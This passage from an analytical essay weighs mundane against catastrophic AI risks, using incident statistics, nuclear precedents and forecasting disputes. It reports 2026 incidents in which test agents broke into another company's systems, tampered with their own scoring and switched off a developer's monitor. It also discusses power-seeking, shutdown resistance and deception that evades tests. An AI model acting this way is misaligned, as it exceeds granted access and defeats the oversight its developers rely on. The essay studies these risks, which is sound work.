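Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread as electricity and the internet did, over decades and under human control. In their view, by far the most speculative risk they discuss is catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intent.

In this argument, a risk is speculative if nobody knows whether its true value is zero and further observation or research could settle the question. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. By contrast, a 10% estimate for nuclear war in the next decade mostly reflects how unpredictable events are, and more observation is unlikely to settle it.

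A speculative risk can still be large. If *p* is the probability that a danger is real and *L* is the loss it would cause, the expected loss is *pL* under either kind of uncertainty. The two kinds differ in the value of waiting. Suppose protection costs *K* and is worth buying if the danger is real, and research costing *c* would show in time whether it is. Doing the research first costs *c* + *pK* on average, which is less than the cost of protecting at once whenever *c* is less than (1 − *p*)*K*. At *p* = 2%, doing the research first is cheaper unless it costs at least 98% as much as the protection. But if the answer would arrive too late, there is nothing to gain by waiting.

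So the definition supports studying misalignment before imposing costly restrictions, but not ignoring it. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major goal, though they would direct more research money to neglected questions such as how criminals and other threat actors actually use AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect alignment failures to be caught in time because of how organizations adopt technology. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible ignores traffic laws, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before they trust it with anything important. A system that only pretends to behave is a harder case. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, "albeit an important one", and point out that developers can examine a system's internals and use AI to help detect deception.

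The Hugging Face incident somewhat weakens this reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor expect risks to come mainly from deployment, and they expect agents trained to maximize a single objective over a long period to be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended settings. But OpenAI's agents were still in testing when they gained unauthorized access to another company's systems while pursuing a benchmark result. In defence of the normal-technology view, the agents had not passed the successively harder trials on which Narayanan and Kapoor rely. OpenAI says in its technical report that the models lacked the safeguards it uses in its products, and that the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype it never intended to release. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of adoption still holds, but it is less reassuring if a system can do harm before anyone adopts it.

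None of this rests on incident counts. Narayanan and Kapoor value the AI Incident Database but warn that its news reports pass through a "selective and biased process", which amounts to rejecting premise 2. Their own ranking of harms would also do badly in a count. If AI is normal technology, they write, the most important risks are systemic ones such as entrenched discrimination, inequality and the decline of the free press. Few of these happen as an event on a particular day. In Atherton's batch of 148 entries, public-sector decisions, jobs, pricing and profiling together accounted for 13. (Narayanan and Kapoor are equally sceptical of numerical estimates of catastrophe, a criticism that belongs to "The case that catastrophes leave no frequency record".)

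### Learning from failures

Engineers usually need to see a failure more than once to know whether they have fixed it. Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars as an example. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data and then better software. For safety, each round could expand only so far beyond the last, so the process took more than two decades. They add that companies with poor safety practices suffered as a result. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind its rival Waymo, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

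The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) extends this reasoning to the Hugging Face attack, which it compares with the Morris worm of November 1988. A Cornell graduate student released a program meant to measure the size of the network, and a bug made it overwhelm about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet. Administrators who happened to know one another improvised a defence. The incident led to the creation of the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon, and later of similar teams elsewhere. The essay argues that society should treat such accidents as a gift when it can understand them, and build the capacity to respond before a malicious attacker appears.

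The worm weakens the strictest version of the feedback argument, that defenders improve only against failures that recur, because a single event was enough to start CERT. It supports a more modest version, since people learned from the worm because it did limited damage and they could take its code apart. They also learned slowly. CERT began with four part-time workers, and according to the essay, the work was completed in 2005 and there is no such luxury of time now. This history is reassuring if the first serious failure is a small one. Charles Perrow, the sociologist who coined the phrase "normal accidents", was less reassured by Three Mile Island. He concluded that complex systems make some accidents inevitable, so society might redesign or abandon them.

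The feedback argument depends on repetition, but it doesn't need the counts in the incident databases. An engineer needs to know how often a system fails per run before and after a change, and the share of fraud in a public database doesn't show that. Exotic failures can also recur in a laboratory, where a developer can repeat a test for deception thousands of times. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note that such tests are already standard in evaluating powerful models. The argument therefore favours failures that developers can reproduce, which may include some exotic ones.

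### Attention taken from present victims

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 critique of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and a co-author. Three days later the four replied through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR 2023), objecting that a focus on hypothetical risks ignores actual harms, including the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. Mitchell told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*): "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

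Alex Hanna and Bender developed the point in their Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that helps employers underpay workers. They accused corporate labs of using talk of extinction to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios".

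One part of this argument is the moral claim that people AI has already harmed are owed a remedy, regardless of any calculation about the future. Someone wrongfully arrested because of a faulty face match has the same complaint whether such arrests make up 1% of a database or half of it. Another part is an empirical claim about where attention goes, which "Whether the two priorities compete for money, people and attention" tests. The third is a judgement about the technology. Hanna and Bender compared language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls and called the idea of all-powerful machines going rogue a fantasy. This part of the argument has held up worst, because an agent that breaks into a company is far more capable than a Magic 8 Ball, even though it is far from all-powerful.

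A coalition of civil-society groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, Mozilla and Public Citizen, took a milder position in a letter about the US government's AI Safety Institute. According to Data & Society's *Ensuring AI Safety Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now* (2024), the coalition insisted that addressing theoretical risks begins with addressing present harms, and that emerging concerns should not overshadow well-known ones. This position gives a reason to fund audits of hiring software but no particular reason to cut research on deception.

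### Defences that work whatever the cause

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly propose building resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. They argue that the strongest defences lie downstream of AI models, where harm would occur. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but email filters, browser protections and staff training can still stop the fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same kinds of defence to help against misaligned AI.

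Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups. Three would help whether or not AI turns out to be normal technology: strengthening institutions such as the free press, building technical expertise in government, and creating safeguards such as early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. The fourth, which includes encouraging open model releases, would help if AI is normal technology but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing these measures cautiously.

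In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Thompson (2026) accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's theory on jobs but doubted it on safety, because AI acquires dangerous abilities that even its developers do not foresee. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in 2026, for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that restrictions based on anticipated harms need a stronger justification than restrictions based on demonstrated ones. They argued that limiting access to advanced models would gain a few months at most, because openly available models follow closely behind, while resilience would help "regardless of when or where" risks occur. They noted that the internet survived its early worms through better patching, better browsers and rewards for people who reported flaws. They conceded that those transitions were painful, that schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended,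 and that the US government has been bad at the ordinary policymaking that resilience requires.

Resilience is attractive because we can judge its value without knowing how expected losses divide between mundane and exotic failures. Let *M* be the expected loss from mundane failures and *E* the expected loss from exotic ones. A defence that prevents a fraction *a* of the first and *b* of the second saves *aM* + *bE*. If it works equally well whatever the cause, then *a* = *b* and the saving is *a*(*M* + *E*), which depends only on the total expected loss.

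Real defences only partly achieve this. A bank that requires a second person to approve large transfers can stop both a thief and a misbehaving agent. But an email filter can't stop an agent from switching off its developer's internal monitor, as two OpenAI agents reportedly did, because nothing reaches the filter. In such cases the developer may be the only one able to act. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes a related thesis, which it attributes to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, that controlling AI systems is enough without aligning them.

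This strand depends least on the counts, because it assumes that the mix of harms is unknown. For the same reason, it gives no special priority to documented harms. A hospital that secures its network, for example, prepares for both ransomware gangs and stray AI agents.

### Responses to the 2026 agent incidents

People who share parts of this outlook have mostly read the Hugging Face attack as a story about a company and its choices. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, quotes Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey: "It's not gone rogue." In Woodward's view, the agent did what OpenAI had asked by cheating. In the Hindustan Times article *Primarily a PR story*, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said OpenAI was repeating a tactic from 2019, when it advertised the danger of GPT-2 to imply that its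 technology was powerful.

The public-relations reading is hard to defend as a full explanation. Platformer's columnist Casey Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, notes that OpenAI failed to notice the attack for several days and that law enforcement became involved. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research later found that some of the agents had tried to interfere with their own scoring. OpenAI may still have benefited from the way it told the story.

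Other critics accept the facts but object to how they are described. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, endorses the neuroscientist Anil Seth's complaint about a viral post that described the agents as successive "secret AI civilizations". Seth agreed that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things and that developers must greatly improve their testing and containment. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that investigators from the US Senate, the Federal Trade Commission and several states may build OpenAI's defence for it if they concentrate on how the model behaved and neglect management's decisions. The "Stochastic Parrots" researchers likewise wrote in 2023 that accountability lies with the builders of AI systems.

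None of these responses depends on how rare such attacks are, and the one about accountability seems right. It is also compatible with concern about alignment, since a company that must answer for what its agents do has more reason to find out why they do it. The Uber case shows why both the company and its technology need investigating. The NTSB blamed the company's safety culture, but the car's software had also failed to identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, and better management alone would not have fixed that.

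## The case that catastrophes leave no frequency record

People who prioritize alignment failures rarely dispute that fraud, fabricated text and careless configuration fill the incident databases. They argue that the worst failure AI could cause has not happened yet and might happen only once, so defenders can learn very little about it from counting past incidents. This challenges premise 4, the claim that a cause's share of incidents tracks its share of expected loss. But a lack of past cases doesn't justify the priority by itself, since alien invasions have no past cases either. They also have to explain how the disaster would come about.

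### Why some researchers expect a failure nobody has recorded

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) that companies are racing to build systems that match or exceed human experts at almost any mental task, while nobody knows how to make such systems reliably behave as their developers intend. Developers can describe what they forbid only approximately, which is good enough when a system can easily reach its goal without breaking any reading of the rules. When the goal and the rules conflict, a strong optimizer will search for readings that satisfy the letter of the rules, as corporate lawyers do with the law. Staying switched on also helps with nearly any goal, so a system might come to resist shutdown without being asked to, or a person might give it that aim.

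Because the possible loss is so large, Bengio wants very strong evidence before society concludes that there is nothing to worry about, and he finds that the arguments for not worrying often fall far short of that standard.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the foundation Open Philanthropy, divides the worry about power-seeking AI into six claims covering the years up to 2070. The claims concern systems that outperform the best humans at skills such as science, strategy or persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would affect those plans.

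1. Developers will be able to build such systems at an affordable cost.
2. They will have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that sometimes do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do great damage, say more than $1 trillion in total.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
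6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Each claim's probability assumes that the earlier claims are true, so multiplying the probabilities gives the probability that all the claims are true. Carlsmith arrived at about 5%, then raised his estimate to above 10% in May 2022. Small changes in the individual probabilities can change the result a lot. With made-up inputs, six claims at 60% each give a little under 5%, while six at 70% give about 12%.

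Carlsmith also explains why the accident records of other technologies might mislead. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. A capable, power-seeking system would work against the people trying to contain it, so the damage might keep growing after they noticed it.

Both arguments concern systems more capable than those in use when their authors wrote. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed to permanently escape human control. They considered only evidence published before December 2025, so their assessment does not cover the agent incidents of 2026. They also reported that some experts think outcomes as bad as human extinction are plausible, while others think AI will never gain the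 necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour first.

### What four quiet years rule out

Suppose that AI catastrophes happen at random at an average rate of λ a year. The probability of seeing none in *n* years is *e*^(−λ*n*). The highest rate that a clean record leaves standing, at the usual 95% level, is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

*e*^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

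By the statisticians' rule of three, if an event has not happened in n years, the 95% upper bound on its yearly rate is about 3/n. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so the world has had about four years of widely used chatbots, and the bound is 0.75 catastrophes a year. Four years without a catastrophe therefore exclude a rate of one a year, but not one every two years or one every billion years. Excluding a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year this way would take 30,000 years without a catastrophe.

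The absence of a catastrophe so far slightly favours the sceptics. Suppose someone starts out thinking that a yearly rate of 5% and a yearly rate of 0.01% are equally likely. After four years without a catastrophe, they should put 45% on the higher rate and 55% on the lower.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) uses the space shuttle Challenger to show how a clean record can lull engineers. Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth, in 1986. At 95% confidence, that record could not exclude a failure rate as high as 28% per flight. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, reported that NASA managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 flights, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The fleet lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The engineers were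 closer partly because they had looked at components. They knew, for example, that hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the boosters on earlier flights that counted as successes.

Counting conversations instead of years seems to give a much stronger result. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If each held just one conversation a week, that would make about 36 billion a year. That total is the exposure, the amount of use in which an incident could have happened. One year without a catastrophe would then bound the hazard rate, the number of incidents per conversation, at about 1 in 12 billion.

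If people hold another 36 billion conversations next year, multiplying that number by this bound per conversation gives an upper bound of three catastrophes for the year. The rule of three gives the same bound after one quiet year, so counting conversations instead of years adds no information. Growth in use raises the bound. If use doubled every year, four quiet years would bound the fifth at 3.2 catastrophes, compared with 0.75 if use had stayed level.

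The small bound per conversation also holds only for systems and uses like those in the count. It is good evidence against a failure that could arise in any ordinary chat, but it has little bearing on an agent with access to a developer's own servers, or on next year's model. The bound also depends on each conversation being a separate trial. If a model behaved well because it had no opportunity to misbehave, a billion uneventful chats would reveal no more than a handful.

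A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it. If the chance of extinction per century were 1 in 10 on one planet and 1 in a million on another, every living historian on either planet would count zero extinctions, so historians could not use that count to tell which planet they lived on.

Philosophers call this an observation selection effect and disagree about how far it applies. A well-known counterexample is a prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen. He could not have noticed any other result, yet he would be right to suspect that they meant to miss. Humanity's long survival may likewise be some evidence that extinction is rare, but even if so, four years of AI add almost nothing to that evidence. The effect disappears for catastrophes that most people would survive. Those would leave plenty of witnesses, so the clean record is evidence about how often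 they happen, limited by the 3/*n* bound.

### Expected loss with nothing to count

An example with invented figures shows how this affects premise 4. Suppose mundane AI failures cost $1 billion every year, and an exotic failure costing $10 trillion, about a tenth of the world's annual output, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. The exotic failure's expected loss is then $10 trillion / 10,000 = $1 billion a year, the same as that of the mundane failures.

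Someone who estimated mundane and exotic losses from a four-year record would almost always find $4 billion of mundane losses and no exotic ones, because a catastrophe would occur within those years only about 4 times in 10,000. They would conclude that mundane failures account for all of the expected loss, when they account for half of it. Counting more carefully would not help, because there would still be no exotic incidents to count.

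If *M* is the yearly loss from mundane harms and *L* is the loss from the catastrophe, the two expected yearly losses are equal when the catastrophe's yearly probability is *M*/*L*. The table gives this break-even probability for several invented cases, with the number of years without a catastrophe needed to rule it out under the rule of three.

| Mundane loss per year | Cost of the catastrophe | Break-even yearly probability | Quiet years needed to exclude it |
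|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| $10 billion | $10 trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| $100 billion | $10 trillion | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| $100 billion | $100 trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |

So premise 4 fails as a general rule. A cause's share of incidents doesn't measure its share of expected loss when one cause might do tens of thousands of times more damage in a single event than another does in a year. But this doesn't show that exotic failures matter more. At a yearly probability of 1 in 10 million, the same $10 trillion catastrophe would have an expected loss of only $1 million a year, a thousandth of the mundane loss. The comparison depends on the catastrophe's probability. Even if the expected losses were equal, the best division of effort would also depend on how much an additional person or dollar would achieve on each side.

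### How nuclear engineers judged accidents that had not happened

In the early 1970s, American nuclear engineers needed to know how likely a reactor core was to melt and release radiation over a populated area, which had never happened at a large commercial plant. The US government commissioned the Reactor Safety Study, which a team under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 1975. The team estimated the probability from the failure rates of a plant's parts.

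The team's main tool was the fault tree. An analyst starts from an unwanted event, such as the loss of emergency cooling, and works backwards to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that would produce it. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of two failures if both are needed and roughly adds them if either is enough. The inputs come from ordinary parts such as pumps and valves, which fail often enough for engineers to count the failures.

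Multiplying the probabilities of individual failures can underestimate the chance that they happen together if they share a cause. Suppose two pumps each fail to start once in 100 attempts. If they fail independently, both fail together once in 10,000 attempts. If one in 20 of each pump's failures comes from something that disables both, such as a technician wrongly adjusting the pair, joint failure becomes about six times as likely. In March 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama accidentally set fire to the insulation around electrical cables. The fire disabled many of the plant's safety systems at once.

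Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and its summary compared the risk to the public from 100 reactors with the risk from meteorites. A review group under the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed fault trees in 1978 but found that the team had greatly understated its uncertainty. In January 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary. Two months later, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

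The accident began with a minor fault. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out when the valve received the signal to close, so the operators thought the valve was shut. They believed the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling.

Three Mile Island suggested that the fault trees built by Rasmussen's team were a better guide to which failures mattered than to how often a core would melt. The team had found that small leaks and operator errors contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a large pipe, which regulators had concentrated on. The accident also released little radiation, which fitted their finding that most core melts would kill few people. But American power reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by then, and at the team's estimate of 1 core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, they had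 only about a 2% chance of a melt in all that time. One accident can't refute the estimate, but it is consistent with the review group's complaint.

The regulator also began to study precursors, lesser events that contain some of the steps a catastrophe would need. The Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which it started in 1979, uses the reports that plants must file about abnormal events. For each event, analysts mark the parts that really failed as failed in the plant's fault tree and calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. An event counts as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million. Adding up the probabilities gives a rate:

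λ ≈ Σ *p*ₖ / *T*

Here *p*ₖ is the probability that precursor *k* would have led to core damage, and *T* is the total number of reactor-years. Ten precursors with a 1 in 100 chance each, over 100 reactor-years, would give a rate of 1 in 1,000 a year, even if no core had ever been damaged. The rule of three would exclude only rates above 3 in 100 a year.

The programme's first report, published in 1982, found 169 precursors between 1969 and 1979 and put the frequency of severe core damage at about 1.7 to 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years. That was more than 30 times Rasmussen's figure for core melts, a somewhat narrower category, and the nuclear industry disputed the estimate as much too high. But the method could have identified a warning of the Three Mile Island accident in advance. In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had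 also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and they found the problem in time, but the lesson did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control that could be the start of a fault tree for AI. A system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use that ability, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. Carlsmith's six claims have a similar structure. Neither tree has inputs as good as the failure rates of pumps, because nobody has observed thousands of highly capable systems and counted how many turned against their developers.

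The safeguards might also share a cause of failure. A deceptive model might mislead both its testers and its users, and a monitor built from a copy of the same model might let the deception through. Carlsmith also expects "warning shots", the equivalent of precursors, to become rarer as systems get better at predicting which misbehaviour people will catch. A falling count of precursors is good news at a nuclear plant because a valve can't deliberately conceal a fault, but with AI it could mean either improvement or concealment. The agent incidents of 2026 are the first serious candidates for AI precursors.

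### A feared accident that did not come

In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues asked scientists worldwide to hold off on certain experiments that spliced genes from one organism into another. They feared that gut bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses or genes for antibiotic resistance might escape from a laboratory and spread. In February 1975, at a conference at Asilomar in California, researchers agreed to resume most of the work under containment rules that became stricter as the apparent danger rose. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines in 1976.

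Researchers then tested the fear and found that the weakened bacteria used in laboratories survived poorly in the human gut. When they put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them, the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The guidelines became looser from the late 1970s, and the epidemic never happened. In 1982 American regulators approved insulin made by modified bacteria.

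Sceptics of AI catastrophe can fairly cite this case, since knowledgeable people sincerely feared an unprecedented disaster and were wrong about the danger. The evidence that they were wrong comes mainly from experiments on the bacteria, because fifty years without a disaster exclude only rates above about 6% a year. Researchers could run those experiments because Berg's group had taken the fear seriously before there were any victims. The pause lasted only months and covered a few kinds of experiment. Comparable tests may be harder for AI, because models may recognize a test and change their behaviour during it, which bacteria could not do. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for AI models to distinguish tests from real use.

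### The dispute over catastrophe probabilities

If the matter depends on the probability, we need to estimate it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody can estimate it well enough to justify government action. They see three ways a forecaster could persuade a sceptic and think all of them fail.

A forecaster could count similar past events, as a car insurer does with accidents, but only if there is a suitable set of them, called a reference class. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, argues that even political events that seem unique belong to such classes, and that a Greek exit from the euro would be one more case of a state leaving an international agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that extinction from AI is far less like anything in the past, and that animal extinctions or the industrial revolution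 do not help in judging whether people would lose control of a superintelligent system.

A forecaster could instead calculate the risk from a theory. Astronomers do this for asteroids large enough to end civilization, though none has struck in recorded history. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can estimate the frequency of large ones from how frequency falls with size. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. This method depends on the same physics governing small and large impacts. Nobody has shown that a comparable law connects chatbot errors or deepfake scams to loss of control over AI.

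Without a frequency record, estimates of catastrophic risk rest on judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and experienced forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. The median among superforecasters, people with proven records on other questions, was 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less.

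Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' median estimate is about 1 in 20,000 a year and the experts' is about 1 in 2,600. The break-even probability in the $10 trillion illustration, 1 in 10,000, lies between them. Reasonable people could therefore prioritize either kind of failure, depending on which forecasters they trust. The comparison is rough, because extinction would cost far more than $10 trillion and lesser catastrophes would presumably be more likely.

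Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records cannot show which forecasters estimate small probabilities accurately, either. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below ε = 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this affects only a fraction ε of the forecasts. On those, it worsens the logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy, by about ε on average, so the two forecasters' average scores differ by only about ε², or 0.0001. The average of *N* scores varies by chance by about √(0.1/*N*). Making that variation much smaller than ε² requires *N* of the order of 1/ε⁴, or 100 million forecasts. The Brier score, another common measure, would require about a trillion.

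The calculation is right for that mixture of questions, but the result depends heavily on the mixture. If the forecasters faced only rare events, the cautious one would give 1% to every event. If none of 300 independent events happened, that would be enough to discredit the figure, because a true 1% would produce that result only about 5% of the time. Evaluators could therefore detect a general habit of exaggerating rare dangers, but they could not tell whether someone who is good at judging rare floods or bankruptcies is also good at judging AI. The reference-class objection holds up on that point.

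Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most estimates of extinction risk from AI are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The logarithmic score also gives an unlimited penalty to a forecaster who calls an event impossible if it then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to guess too high. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out reasons why forecasters might guess too low, because they think governments, which are using high estimates to justify restrictions, should bear the burden of proof.

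Bengio agrees that no quantitative model of AI catastrophe exists and that polls of experts are not enough to drive policy. But he thinks the polls deserve some weight, as economists' long-range forecasts do, and that arguments about how a system might acquire dangerous goals do too. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore simple surveys of researchers.

The two sides also disagree about whether prioritizing extinction risk is a form of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite loss should decide what a person does. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is, because treating extinction as an almost infinite loss would make it everyone's top priority however unlikely it was. Bengio answers that the probabilities are not tiny, since the median AI researcher in a December 2023 survey gave extinction-level harm a 5% chance, and that losses need not be infinite to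 be unacceptable. His answer works if the 5% is a meaningful estimate, which is the point in dispute. The $10 trillion illustration uses a finite loss but still needs a probability.

In his earlier *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio suggested handling uncertain probabilities by averaging over a range of estimates, such as those from a poll of experts. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a forecasting contest, calculates a best estimate of about 1.6% but warns that averages mislead when the estimates span several orders of magnitude. Suppose nine experts say 0.1% and a tenth says 50%. The average is about 5%, which none of them believes. It is still the right figure for calculating expected loss if each expert is equally likely to be right. But it hides the more useful fact that most of the danger lies in the case where the tenth expert is right, so finding out whether that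 is the case would help a lot.

Uncertainty also undermines confident reassurance, because if nobody can justify an estimate of 10%, nobody can justify 1 in a million either. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they can't know whether the lower forecasts are too high. Yet they also write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is a judgement about the quantity they call too uncertain to estimate. Their stronger argument is that restrictions based on a guess are illegitimate, because a democratic state that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept.

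That argument is strongest against costly and coercive measures such as halting AI development. It is much weaker against paying researchers to study deception, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. So their critique does little to support premise 4. It removes one way of showing that exotic failures deserve more effort, but it does not make the incident counts any more informative about catastrophe.

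### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe the policy problem as an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and governments that wait for conclusive proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. (Kapoor belonged to the report's writing group and Narayanan was a senior adviser, though neither necessarily endorses all of it.)

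The earlier comparison between paying *K* for protection at once and paying *c* for research first assumed that the research would finish in time. Dropping that assumption shows what the dilemma depends on. Let *q* be the chance that a real danger strikes before the research is finished, with *p* still the probability that the danger is real and *L* the loss it would cause. Doing the research first then costs, on average:

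*c* + *p*[(1 − *q*)*K* + *qL*]

Suppose, with invented figures, that a danger has a 2% chance of being real (*p*), protection costs $50 billion (*K*), research costs $1 billion (*c*) and the catastrophe would cause $10 trillion in losses (*L*). If there is no chance that a real danger strikes before the research is done (*q* = 0), doing research first has an expected cost of $2 billion, compared with $50 billion for protecting first. Research first remains cheaper until *q* reaches about 24%. Above that, a government should protect first, even though the danger is 98% likely to be imaginary.

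Much of the disagreement is therefore about time. Bengio thinks highly capable systems might be only a few years away, while laws and treaties take years or decades, so he treats *q* as high. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, which would leave time to learn.

Casper and colleagues argue that policymakers can escape part of the dilemma by adopting process regulation, which governs how developers work, as a rule requiring nutrition labels does in the food industry. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient does. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because those rules produce the missing evidence. Their 15 proposals include registering advanced models with governments, independent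 risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and compulsory reports of serious incidents.

Casper and colleagues also argue that existing evidence is lopsided because companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company patched the problem and never published a report on the causes. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation for decades. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the 17 signatories of a prominent appeal for evidence-based AI policy had industry ties that the original article did not disclose. This is a good reason to check who is asking for more evidence, but it doesn't show that the request is wrong in a given case.

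Process rules have drawbacks too, because they create paperwork and companies fear that the documents will lead to lawsuits or stricter laws. Casper and colleagues reply that stricter laws would follow only if the evidence persuaded policymakers to pass them. The sceptics have little reason to object to process rules in principle, since Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, and ways for governments to respond faster to new evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a summary of points of agreement among AI researchers worldwide, urges policymakers to establish more transparency and reporting by developers of the most advanced systems.

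Compulsory reporting also made the nuclear precursor programme possible, since its analysts could assess a stuck valve only because the plant had to report it to the regulator. When Casper and colleagues compared the EU and six countries in February 2025, only the EU had enacted a law requiring AI developers to report incidents.

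## The case that mundane and exotic failures overlap, from the AI agent incidents of 2026

Some people argue that one incident can be both mundane and exotic, although so far each has had to count as one or the other. They say the two words often describe different parts of the same incident. "Mundane" usually describes how a failure became possible, for example because someone left a connection open. "Exotic" describes what the AI system then did and what it was aiming at. That would explain why three of the eleven agent entries sorted earlier could move from the agent's column to the operator's without any new facts about them.

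Several people close to the 2026 incidents have come to this view. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's incidents to "a failure of operational security, as well as two alignment issues". Narayanan and Kapoor, who had relied mainly on defences outside the model, now argue that preventing a loss of control takes both better alignment and stronger external safeguards, according to The Indian Express.

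The claim that mundane and exotic failures overlap has a weaker and a stronger form. The weaker form is that a single incident can involve both an ordinary human mistake and an AI system pursuing aims nobody gave it. The stronger form is that the same work prevents both kinds of failure, so nobody has to choose which to prioritize. Four cases from 2026 can be used to test both forms.

Most of the evidence about motive in these cases comes from the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. That text may not match what produced the behaviour, so *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study from Georgetown University, uses words such as "believed" only to report what the text contains. The same caution applies to every motive described here.

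### The attack on Hugging Face

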